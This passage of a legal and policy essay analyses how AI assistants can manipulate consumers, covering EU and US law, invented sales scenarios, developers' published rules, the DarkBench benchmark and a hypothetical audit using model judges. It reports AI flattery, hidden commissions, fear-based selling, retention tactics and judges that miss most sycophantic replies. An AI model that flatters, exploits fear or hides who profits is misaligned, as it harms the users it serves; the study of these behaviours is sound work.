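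An enforcer can use the size of the effect once it has found something wrong with the method. If an assistant sells far less after it reveals a commission, the commission was probably material to customers, and the drop in sales helps to estimate how much the company gained by hiding it.

### The European rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that materially distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that do so by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They have been in force since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory.

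Two days later, the Commission published non-binding guidelines (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Another version is dated 29 July 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that under the guidelines a system can be manipulative even if nobody intended to deceive. "Lawful persuasion" may appeal to emotion as well as reason if the system explains its objectives and how it works. Personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

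The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the harm's severity, scale, duration and cumulative effects among the relevant factors. An unwanted $20 subscription would probably not count as significant harm to one customer. The American tests are easier to meet when each customer loses so little.

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC object that the harm threshold effectively permits manipulation until it does enough damage. They also point out that the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't cover loneliness or grief, although companion chatbots are especially likely to attract lonely or grieving people. This is a gap, but the ban on manipulative techniques covers everyone, so it could still protect a lonely user if the harm was serious enough.

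Krook is more concerned about harm that builds up slowly. He thinks the Act is unlikely to stop a chatbot from worsening someone's mental health through months of seemingly insignificant conversations. Eight weeks of covert argument had a small effect, but that experiment measured views on an economic policy, not the effects of emotional dependence, so it does not resolve his concern.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a commercial decision she would not otherwise have taken. It has no threshold of significant harm. In the directive, the average consumer is reasonably well informed. If a practice affects a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the standard is the average member of that group. The FTC has a similar rule for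 practices aimed at children or the terminally ill.

The clinic and BEUC argue that the average-consumer test ignores the imbalance of power between users and platforms, and that the directive does not cover manipulative design. The second criticism seems overstated. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission already discusses dark patterns and accepts that vulnerability can depend on the situation. Under Article 9 of the directive, courts must also consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. That could help someone in acute grief even if she belongs to no recognised vulnerable group.

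On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive. It is not yet law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would keep the directive's substance and add nearly twenty specific obligations for digital services. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) finds many valuable ideas in the proposal but leaves open whether it protects consumers well when AI agents are involved.

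### Selling one alarm in three ways

Suppose Helen, who is 74 and lives alone in New York, is thinking about paying $35 a month for a pendant that calls for help if she falls. In each of three conversations, an AI assistant uses only true arguments, and she buys the pendant.

**The assistant openly works for the seller.** Helen visits the manufacturer's website, where the assistant says it is part of the sales team. It tells her that falls are common at her age, that the pendant works in the shower, and what it costs.

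This sale is lawful under all three tests, even if the assistant persuades three times as many visitors as the company's old brochure did. Helen knows who is talking and what she is buying. The company gains from her decision, but not from a mistake or misplaced trust.

The result would change if the assistant left out a fact she needed, for example, that the pendant requires a mobile signal and her house has none. Too much information could also be a problem. If the assistant makes 37 claims and mentions the price only in passing near the end, an enforcer could argue that the other claims overshadowed it.

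**The assistant presents itself as Helen's own adviser.** She now hears the same arguments from a general-purpose assistant she has used for a year. Its maker promises it works only for her, but the pendant company pays the maker $60 for each sale.

The arguments are still true, but Helen wrongly thinks the recommendation is independent. As with Denise's loan, the hidden commission could make the sale both deceptive and abusive.

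The company might reply that it recommended the best pendant on the market and that she would have bought it anyway. If so, she suffered little or no injury, and a claim of unfairness would probably fail. The reply would not defeat a claim of deception, but it would weaken a claim of abusiveness, because the CFPB's windfall question is about what the company gained from her trust.

The e-book study offers the company some support. After participants learned that the chatbot had been steering them, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points. But the comparison is weak because the pendant costs $420 a year.

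The safest course is to tell Helen, before recommending the pendant, that the assistant's maker earns $60 if she buys it and has told the assistant to promote it.

**The assistant responds to anxiety it detects.** Helen returns to the manufacturer's website at two in the morning, and the assistant again introduces itself as a seller. She writes that her neighbour fell and lay on the kitchen floor for a day, and that she has not slept since. The assistant infers that Helen is frightened, so it describes what can happen to people who fall and are not found, and offers to activate a pendant that night.

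Future assistants may not need such a message to detect fear. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a study in which 24 people debated a chatbot while wearing a headset that could read their heart rate and pupil size. A seller with these signals could detect a customer's anxiety before she mentioned it.

In this conversation the assistant said nothing false and did not hide whom it works for. If the company gave the price clearly, a claim of deception would be weak. Unfairness is also hard to show, because the product is genuine and Helen could have closed the window. An enforcer would have to argue that the sale was abusive because Helen's fear left her unable to protect her own interests.

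The customer's fear alone cannot make the sale abusive, since most people buy a fall alarm because they worry about falling. A good human salesman would also respond to what she said about her neighbour. The company goes further if it instructs the assistant to increase her fear, press her to decide before morning, or not mention that the watch she already owns detects falls. That omission might also be deceptive.

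The company's own data could help distinguish a useful response from exploitation. In a hypothetical test, it gives 1,000 anxious customers its usual pitch and another 1,000 a pitch tailored to their anxiety. The usual pitch sells 200 pendants, and 20 of those customers cancel after a month. The tailored pitch sells 320, but 130 cancel.

With the tailored pitch, the company therefore keeps 190 customers instead of 180, but 110 more people pay $35 for something they soon reject, or $3,850 in total. If only 32 of the 320 had cancelled, the cancellation rate would have matched the usual pitch's 10%, and the tailoring might simply have helped more people find a product they wanted. Cancellations are imperfect evidence, though, because some customers forget to cancel and others find it too difficult.

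European law is similarly hard to apply to this sale. Helen's anxiety is not one of the vulnerabilities listed in the AI Act. Even if her age brings her within a protected group, $35 a month is unlikely to count as significant harm. The directive's provision on exploiting a misfortune fits better, but it applies only if the trader was aware of the misfortune. If no one but the assistant read her message, the company could dispute that it knew, as it could in Kansas.

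The company would have a much stronger defence if it told the assistant to respond differently to signs of fear. The assistant could acknowledge what happened to Helen's neighbour, mention the watch, state the price and suggest that she decide in the morning.

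## Writing the standard into a model's rules and testing for it

The company that sells Helen's pendant could tell its assistant to state the price and let a frightened customer decide in the morning. That instruction protects her only if the model follows it, and the company won't know whether it does unless someone checks. Turning a legal test into something an auditor can measure is hard. Gillis and colleagues tried it with the unfairness test, using a simulated lender, and found too little guidance even on what counts as a substantial injury. Developers of AI assistants already publish rules on honesty, flattery and manipulation, which are at least a starting point.

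### What developers already write

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a guide for models in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. An assistant that followed these values would have told the pensioner that his letters were safe.

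To avoid flattery, the model should approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask it to take a particular side, but it should not take one merely because she seems to want to hear it. The woman with the restaurant plan should therefore get the same assessment a stranger would get, unless she asks for encouragement. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI criticising both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he may regret it but should leave the decision to him.

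OpenAI also has a few red lines. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, the company commits not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 update did not change the red lines. The red lines are broad, and the commitment does not define manipulation.

Most other rules are defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). "Developers" here means businesses that build on OpenAI's models, such as the pendant company. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI said it gives these businesses broad latitude because those that restrict their users too much will be less competitive. That reasoning works for restrictions users can see, but not for a hidden commission, because a customer who never learns of it has no reason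 to switch.

Anthropic's constitution, a public statement of how its Claude models should act and why, addresses reliance more directly. The January 2026 version says Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to depend on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection. Claude may appeal to emotion only if the appeal is accurate and relevant. A business that builds on Claude can restrict it in many ways but cannot turn it against the business's own customers, for instance by having it invent a deadline. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. A secret commission on Helen's pendant fails that test, while mentioning the danger of falls to someone shopping for a fall alarm probably passes.

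Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. Rules are easier to audit because the auditor knows what to look for. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and do not show what to do in the difficult cases, which auditors will argue about.

A written rule also does little by itself to guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, points out that OpenAI's Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update it had to withdraw. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec's 2026 version.

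### What the law adds

| Question | Consumer law | Developers' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter whether the company gained? | Yes, for a claim that it took unreasonable advantage | Generally no |
| Does the user's vulnerability matter? | Yes, and it can decide the case | Yes, but as one consideration among several |
| Must the conduct concern a product or a sale? | Usually | No |
| Who can change the rule? | Legislatures and courts | The developer and, for many defaults, its business customers |

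A model often cannot tell who profits from its answer, so a rule for the model is poorly suited to judging whether the company gained. An auditor with access to the company's accounts can easily check this. The developers' rules cover an angry email, a political argument or Paul's delusion without requiring proof that the company earned money from the conversation.

A developer could combine the two in a rule like this one, which is invented:

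> If your reply could affect whether someone pays, renews, cancels or shares personal data, correct any relevant mistake you can see, state the price, and say who profits. Do not try to get a decision by heightening the person's fear or by appealing to their affection for you or trust in you. In every conversation, assess a plan or a quarrel the same way no matter whose it is.

The rule avoids the words "manipulate" and "unreasonable", which two reviewers could easily read differently. It mostly describes what a reviewer can find in a transcript, although "heighten" requires judgement. The rule's last sentence also applies outside commerce, and an auditor can test it with the comparison suggested for the restaurant plan. The developer should also prevent business customers from overriding the rule, since they have the strongest motive to do so.

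### What DarkBench measured

The best-known attempt to count such behaviour is *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which the attorneys general cited in their letter. It uses 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour, some written by the researchers and the rest generated by language models. The researchers put each prompt once to each of 14 models and collected 9,240 replies.

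| Category | What counts | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation or criminal advice | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or something else it is not | 35% |
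| Brand bias | Making the company's own products look better than rivals' | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly untruthful to reinforce the user's beliefs | 13% |

The rate averaged 48% across the six categories and ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

These figures do not show how often ordinary users encounter manipulation, because the prompts were written to elicit it. In one retention prompt, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to asks the model to be a friend. A kind answer could count as a dark pattern, though no enforcer would object to it. A harmful essay about starvation diets also counts as one, even if the company gains nothing from it.

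The low rate for sycophancy also gives limited reassurance, because the prompts were about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, such as the claim that the Earth is flat. Models may resist such claims more firmly than a user's account of his marriage. In 2026 research quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations with Claude about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The two studies used different models and methods, so their rates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that an audit for flattery should include personal topics.

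The models in DarkBench date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have replaced them several times since, so the rates are very weak evidence about today's assistants. Developers publish some newer results themselves. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes new benchmarks for emotional reliance and reports that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standard. This result is not independent, because OpenAI both set the standard and ran the test.

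DarkBench's method is now more useful than its results. Three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, judged every reply, and three people labelled 1,680 of the replies to check the models' judgments. The models agreed with the people 86–89% of the time overall. But of the replies that people had labelled sycophantic, Gemini caught only 35%, Claude 43% and GPT-4o 87%. Gemini still agreed with people on 89% of its sycophancy decisions because most replies weren't sycophantic and it usually labelled those correctly. An auditor who reports only overall agreement can therefore hide the fact that a judge misses most cases of the behaviour being tested. The Gemini judge was also more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Gemini models.

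Kran and colleagues also could not systematically test models with the private instructions that companies usually give their assistants. This gap matters more for consumer law, because an order to push the paid plan would be in those instructions. The benchmark used a single reply to each prompt, so it could not detect pressure that builds over a long conversation like Ruth's attempt to cancel. It also judged only text, so it could not show whether anyone believed something false.

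### What users notice and what they do

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made that last criticism of DarkBench in *The Siren Song of LLMs* and studied users instead. They showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one neutral reply and one containing a dark pattern, and asked what they noticed, which reply they preferred and how they would respond.

Participants readily spotted replies that broke a strong social norm or had an obvious commercial purpose, such as those in which the chatbot claimed false authority or pried into private matters. They often missed politeness, flattery and long-windedness, or considered them normal for a chatbot, especially if they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Most resisted a tactic once they recognised it as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

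This affects whether users can avoid the harm, since people can't resist a tactic that looks like ordinary help. The study probably overstates how much people notice, because a user at home sees one reply with no neutral version to compare it to. The sample is too small to give reliable rates, and the participants were reviewing scenarios, not spending their own money.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) planted dark patterns in 55 real websites and recorded how 29 people and five AI agents behaved while doing tasks on them. Both groups avoided preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided guilt-inducing wording and fake reviews more than 85% of the time. Most of the people did not notice that the researchers had altered the sites.

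The study tests whether an agent falls for tricks on web pages, not whether it plays them. An auditor could adapt the method to chat by adding a sales tactic to some conversations and recording who buys. But a purchase would not show what the buyer believed. The record would look the same whether a customer paid because she wanted the plan or because she thought her letters would disappear.

### Asking customers what they understood

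The simplest way to find out whether customers understand a product is to ask them. In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), law professor Lauren Willis proposed requiring companies to prove, through independent testing, that enough of their customers understand the main costs, benefits and risks of what they buy. The regulator would set the required result, and each company would choose how to reach it.

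Companies would lose money under Willis's rule if their customers stayed confused, so they would have a reason to use their marketing skill to inform them. Under a disclosure rule, a company that profits from confusion can just publish the required notice and hope that nobody reads it. An AI assistant is well suited to informing customers because it can find out what a customer believes and correct any mistakes in the same conversation.

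US consumer law does not generally require such tests, but an enforcer could ask for one in a settlement and a company could adopt one voluntarily. An auditor should ask the pensioner what would have happened to his letters if he had not paid. If she asks whether he understood the plan, he will say yes even if he did not. She can then correct any mistake and offer a refund. His response to the offer shows whether the mistake affected his decision.

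A comprehension test has weaknesses. A company might coach customers to pass it or turn away people who are hard to teach, some of whom would benefit from the product. People also forget details that never mattered to them, so a test given months later would exaggerate their confusion. And some exploited customers, such as JPay's or the widower who talks to Maya, may understand everything. Comprehension testing covers deception and most of the abuse of misunderstanding, but catching pressure would also require reviewing conversations.

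### An invented audit

In this invented example, a company offers a free assistant and a $20 plan, and tells the assistant to promote the plan when users reach their message limit. An auditor wants to know whether the assistant manipulates users.

**She defines the conduct first.** She counts a conversation as manipulative if the assistant fails to correct a user's visible mistake about the free version, makes up a deadline, or uses fear, affection or trust to get a sale. Two people separately label several hundred conversations, and she rewrites the definition where they disagree before going further.

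**Next she decides which conversations to sample.** Most chats have nothing to do with money, so she picks those where users reach a limit, renew or try to cancel, and removes names. She also draws an extra sample from users who mention confusion, illness or grief and reports it separately, because an average over all users could hide serious harm to a few.

Then she compares the company's normal assistant with the same assistant without the sales instruction. The company randomly assigns users to one or the other, and she takes 10,000 conversations from each. Using real conversations avoids the risk that a model behaves better because it recognises a test. If the company had also rewarded the model for sales during training, deleting the instruction would not remove the tendency to sell, and she would need to compare it with a model trained without that reward.

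A model judge then reads all 20,000 conversations. It catches 90% of manipulative ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 2% of conversations with the normal assistant are manipulative, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not manipulative | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 6.7% of conversations, more than three times the true rate, and only 180 of its 670 flags (about 27%) are correct. Most are false alarms even though the judge wrongly flags only one innocent conversation in twenty, because there are 49 innocent conversations for every manipulative one.

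If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, she can correct the total. She subtracts the false-flag rate from the share flagged, and divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-flag rate:

(6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%

A small error in the judge's false-flag rate changes the corrected estimate a lot. With the same 670 flags, the estimated share of manipulative conversations would be only 0.8% if the true rate were 6%, and 3.1% if it were 4%. She therefore has to measure that rate on a large set of conversations that people have labelled innocent, taken from this product rather than an older model.

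The comparison between versions is more reliable. Suppose 0.4% of conversations are manipulative without the sales instruction. The judge then flags 534 of them, 136 fewer than with it. Most of the false flags appear in both versions and cancel out, so dividing 136 by 0.85 gives the correct number of extra manipulative conversations, 160. But the auditor needs large samples, because with 1,000 conversations from each version the gap would be about 14 flags, which could easily be chance. She should also check whether the judge makes more mistakes about conversations that mention prices, since these are more common in the sales version.

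**Last, she tests what users understood.** She asks 500 users of each version who had reached the limit, both buyers and non-buyers, what happens to saved work if a user doesn't pay. With the sales instruction, 150 (30%) wrongly believe the work is lost. Without it, 50 (10%) do. The sales instruction therefore seems to have misled about 20 people in every 100. The other 10 in every 100 probably misread the notice about the limit, which a review of the assistant's replies would not have revealed.

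### Setting a threshold

The company should decide what counts as failure before it sees these results, or it will be tempted to choose a threshold it has already met. The law doesn't set a numerical threshold. A practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and abusiveness requires no minimum number of victims.

Different kinds of violation need different thresholds. A false statement about the price is easy to confirm and has no benefit, so a single confirmed case should lead to a correction. For pressure, where reviewers disagree more, the company could require that the sales instruction add no more than 0.2 percentage points to the rate of manipulative conversations. It could also require that at least 90% of users understand what happens if they don't pay. The invented company fails both requirements, because its sales instruction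 adds 1.6 points and only 70% of its users understand what happens.

### What would count as proof in court

In a civil case, an enforcer usually has to show that a fact is more likely than not. A flag that is right 27% of the time cannot prove that any one user was a victim. In a state that fines companies for each violation, treating every flag as a violation would also inflate the penalty. At Florida's maximum of $10,000 for a wilful violation, the penalty could reach $6.7 million if all 670 flags were counted, but only $1.8 million if the count were limited to the 180 correct ones.

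People therefore have to read the flagged conversations. If a reviewer also catches 90% of the manipulative ones and wrongly judges 5% of the others to be manipulative, she will uphold 162 correct flags and about 25 false ones, so 87% of the conversations she upholds will be manipulative. This assumes that her mistakes are independent of the model judge's, which is less likely if she sees its explanation first. A second language model might make the same mistakes as the first. The 20 manipulative conversations the model judge missed are harder to find, since a random 1,000 of the unflagged ones would contain only about two.

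An enforcer who challenges the sales instruction as a practice does not need to identify every victim. The random comparison shows the instruction's effect, so the company cannot blame the difference on the kind of people who use its product. Its lawyers would attack the model judge instead. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal courts deciding whether to admit expert evidence have considered a method's known or potential error rate, so a court might exclude an audit if the model judge's labels were not checked against human ones.

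The comprehension test would probably be the most persuasive evidence of deception, because it measures what customers believed, which is what matters legally, and does not depend on a model judge. The company could still dispute the wording of the question or argue that the mistaken users were unreasonable. The second argument would be difficult to make when 30% of the people who reached the limit were mistaken, compared with only 10% of those whose assistant had no instruction to sell.

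## Deciding who answers for a model's words

A company whose own audit shows that a sales instruction caused its model to mislead one user in five can dispute little about the facts, so its lawyers will raise legal defenses. They can argue that nobody meant the model to write those replies, that the First Amendment protects the replies, that a federal statute shields websites from such claims, or that federal policy overrides the state law behind the case.

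### "Nobody meant the model to say it"

According to ICLE, a person who sues for fraud must generally prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or misleading and meant the listener to rely on it. An enforcer who alleges a deceptive, unfair or abusive practice doesn't have to prove either. Congress originally gave the FTC the power to make companies stop a practice, and a company's motives matter little when the aim is to stop it. A customer who loses $20 because of a false impression is out the same amount whether the company planned it or it arose by accident in training.

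What the company knew, including from its own tests, still matters as evidence. Defamation law, where a case can depend on what the defendant knew, shows what good evidence of knowledge looks like. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sue Google over AI tools that he says invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. As a public figure, he must prove that the people at Google responsible for publishing the statements knew they were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. Starbuck says he sent notices to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the earliest of the 22 statements in his suit dates from 14 August. Adams held that the notices could support his claim because the people who police the model's outputs might have received them and done nothing.

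An enforcer can win a consumer case without showing a link to particular employees, but that link would help justify a larger penalty. A complaint that reached the team training the model is much stronger evidence of the link than a transcript nobody opened.

Starbuck also relies on what the chatbot told him. It said that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system that, by his own account, routinely misrepresents the truth about him. Adams accepted both allegations because at this stage a Delaware judge asks only whether a claim is possible. The chatbot's statements would be poor evidence at trial, since a model that tends to agree with its users may well agree that its maker built it to manipulate them.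 An enforcer should ask for the training records instead.

OpenAI won a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the court found that no reasonable person could have taken ChatGPT's output as fact, given its warnings, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations showed it was not at fault. Such efforts are not a defense under a ban that doesn't require fault. Warnings might help a company whose assistant was asked about a stranger's criminal record, but they would not help a seller that misstated its own fee.

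### The developer and the business that deploys the model

An enforcer cannot sue the assistant itself. Air Canada tried to deny responsibility for what its chatbot told people and failed. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that under the federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, gains access to a computer. Techdirt points out that deciding which person is harder.

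If one company both trains and sells the assistant, as in the pensioner's case, that company is responsible for what the assistant says. Omar's bank might rent its model from a developer, but the bank made the offer, charged the fee and chose to answer customers through software. It is therefore responsible for a false statement about the fee, even if the error came from the developer's training. The bank can try to recover the cost from the developer under their contract, but that dispute doesn't involve Omar.

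The developer's own liability depends on how much it shaped the sale. The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 covers "service providers", including firms that help to design or operate a financial product, but exempts those that only supply a support service of the kind businesses generally buy. A developer that rents the same model to banks and florists would claim the exemption, but it would struggle to do so if it had tuned the model to raise a bank's overdraft enrolments. The Act also covers anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a violation, so the developer's state of mind does matter under that provision.

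Outside finance, the FTC can pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive, but it has become more cautious about doing so with AI. In 2024 it accused Rytr, a writing service, of supplying a tool that could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set aside its order against the company.

| Cause of the misleading reply | Business that deploys the model | Developer |
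|---|---|---|
| The business tells the model to hide a commission | Liable for the practice | Probably not liable, unless it knew and helped |
| Training has left the model prone to flattery | Liable for sales it makes that way | Liable if it advertised candid advice |
| The model ignores the correct price list | Liable for the false price | May owe the business compensation if it promised reliability |

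### "The reply is protected speech"

The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The Supreme Court protects commercial speech largely because buyers need information, which a false price does not provide. ICLE and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) object to the FTC's 2026 proposal on free-speech grounds, but both accept that the agency may pursue false marketing claims. The ACLU also considers dark patterns a proper target for the FTC. Prohibiting a misstatement of Omar's fee or a hidden commission on Denise's loan should therefore raise no serious constitutional problem.

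Advice that promotes no product is a harder case. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law used to convict a man who falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor. Four justices rejected any general exception to First Amendment protection for false statements. ICLE concludes that the FTC would probably fail if it treated an inaccurate answer as the "substantial injury" in an unfairness case.

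That reasoning could undermine the unfairness claim about Paul, whose assistant confirmed his delusion without trying to sell him anything. An enforcer would answer that the injury is the danger to his health, not the falsehood, but a court might still see the claim as a penalty for what the assistant said. The enforcer would be safer challenging a false promise of candid advice, because a judge would not then have to decide whether an assistant may praise a restaurant plan.

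An enforcer has even fewer grounds to act when the product is companionship. The widower pays for conversation, as he might pay for a novel, and most of what Maya says to him has nothing to do with a transaction. But her plea when he tries to cancel does concern a transaction, and Judge Chun's reason for rejecting Amazon's free-speech defence in the Prime case would apply to it.

### What *Garcia* left open

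The best-known ruling on chatbot output came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued, blaming her teenage son's suicide on his conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. The defendants compared such chatbots to computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in the Middle District of Florida, let most of the suit go ahead. In a passage quoted by Legal Newsline, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they are "at this stage". But the Free Speech Center reports that she also ruled that the company could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. She let claims proceed against Google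 over its alleged role in developing the product, which suggests that a company further up the supply chain can't assume it is safe from such claims.

The free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis "cursory". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) reports that the company had no automatic right to appeal at that point and that the case later settled. As a result, no higher court reviewed the order.

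Later decisions have avoided the question. In *Starbuck*, Google assumed for the sake of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on the wider issue. The ACLU cites rulings from California and Hawaii that protect AI-generated political speech, but those cases involved people using AI to express their own views. Another federal court may have to rule on a company's claim to protection. A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

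An enforcer would be unwise to build a case on Conway's doubt that an assistant's replies are speech. People read those replies for information and ideas, and an appeals court could easily find that enough to make them speech. Even then, the Constitution would not automatically protect them, as the law professor Mary Anne Franks says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

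### Whether flattery is an editorial choice

ICLE and the ACLU both rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case where the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about its main feed as protected expression. The ACLU argues that a developer makes similar choices when it writes rules such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and that the FTC may not use consumer law to correct a perceived slant. The ACLU also doubts that disclosure would solve the problem, because courts have rejected laws that made platforms state their policies on contested political topics.

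ICLE also cites a 2014 case in which a federal court in New York refused to apply a public-accommodations law to Baidu, a Chinese search engine accused of censoring pro-democracy material, because choosing and ranking results takes editorial judgement. ICLE thinks chatbots deserve at least as much protection. It also expects competition to discipline developers, since users can leave a chatbot that keeps giving them bad answers. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), the digital-rights group says the government may not install itself as "the arbiter of truth".

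These objections are strong against an agency that grades political answers, but much weaker as a defence of flattery. Competition will not reliably discourage flattery, because the people in the *Science* experiments preferred the flattering model. Flattery also doesn't look much like editing. The ACLU notes that the Court in *Moody* was describing standards that apply regardless of the user, not feeds that simply give people what they appear to want. An assistant that approves of a restaurant plan because the user wrote it is closer to such a feed, since its developer has formed no view about the restaurant. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published rules against flattery, so they could hardly defend it as their message.

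Courts have not agreed on how much protection the design of social media deserves. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block the state's limits on personalised feeds for minors (Davila, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Eight months earlier, another federal judge had blocked an Arkansas ban on features that platforms know can be harmful, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

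### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It does not cover information the service itself developed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider, under the statutory definition reproduced in a California Assembly analysis. A company whose own model wrote a falsehood therefore lacks the strong defence available to a forum that hosts a customer's false post.

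Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, said in 2023 that the law "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, according to Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Wyden said much the same at an event in February 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. But lawmakers' later statements do not bind judges, and the legal scholar Jess Miers warned at the same event against excluding AI from Section 230 entirely. AI products also rank, sort and edit other people's material, which Section 230 has long protected.

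Her point could matter to shoppers. If the assistant that sells Helen's pendant quotes a customer's false claim about battery life, the company may have a defence. If the assistant instead summarises the reviews and leaves out the complaints about the battery, the summary is the company's own statement.

The law professor Eric Goldman suggests, in an article quoted by Reason, that the law might come to treat a model and the user who prompts it as co-creators. That would make most sense when a user tricks a model into writing something illegal, but Omar only asked about a fee. His bank might argue instead that the text came from someone else, because the developer's model wrote it. If the bank had supplied the sales instructions and prices, it would be responsible at least in part.

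Companies have mostly not raised Section 230 as a defense in these cases. Character Technologies did not raise it in *Garcia*, according to a lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), and Google did not include it among its three grounds for dismissal in *Starbuck*. Quinn Emanuel found in April 2026 that the early chatbot suits mostly concerned product design, the duty of care and ordinary defamation law. In *Bouck*, a case about advertising on social media, a court let plaintiffs argue that a platform's generative AI tools had made it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling is an early one that does not bind other courts.

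### Whether federal policy overrides the states

Federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws "that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The order cannot preempt a state law by itself. In its draft statement, the FTC reasons that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers conflicts with the FTC Act. When it announced the draft, the FTC said Colorado's AI law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent of any conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed the regulations at the centre of the dispute and passed a revised law on automated decisions.

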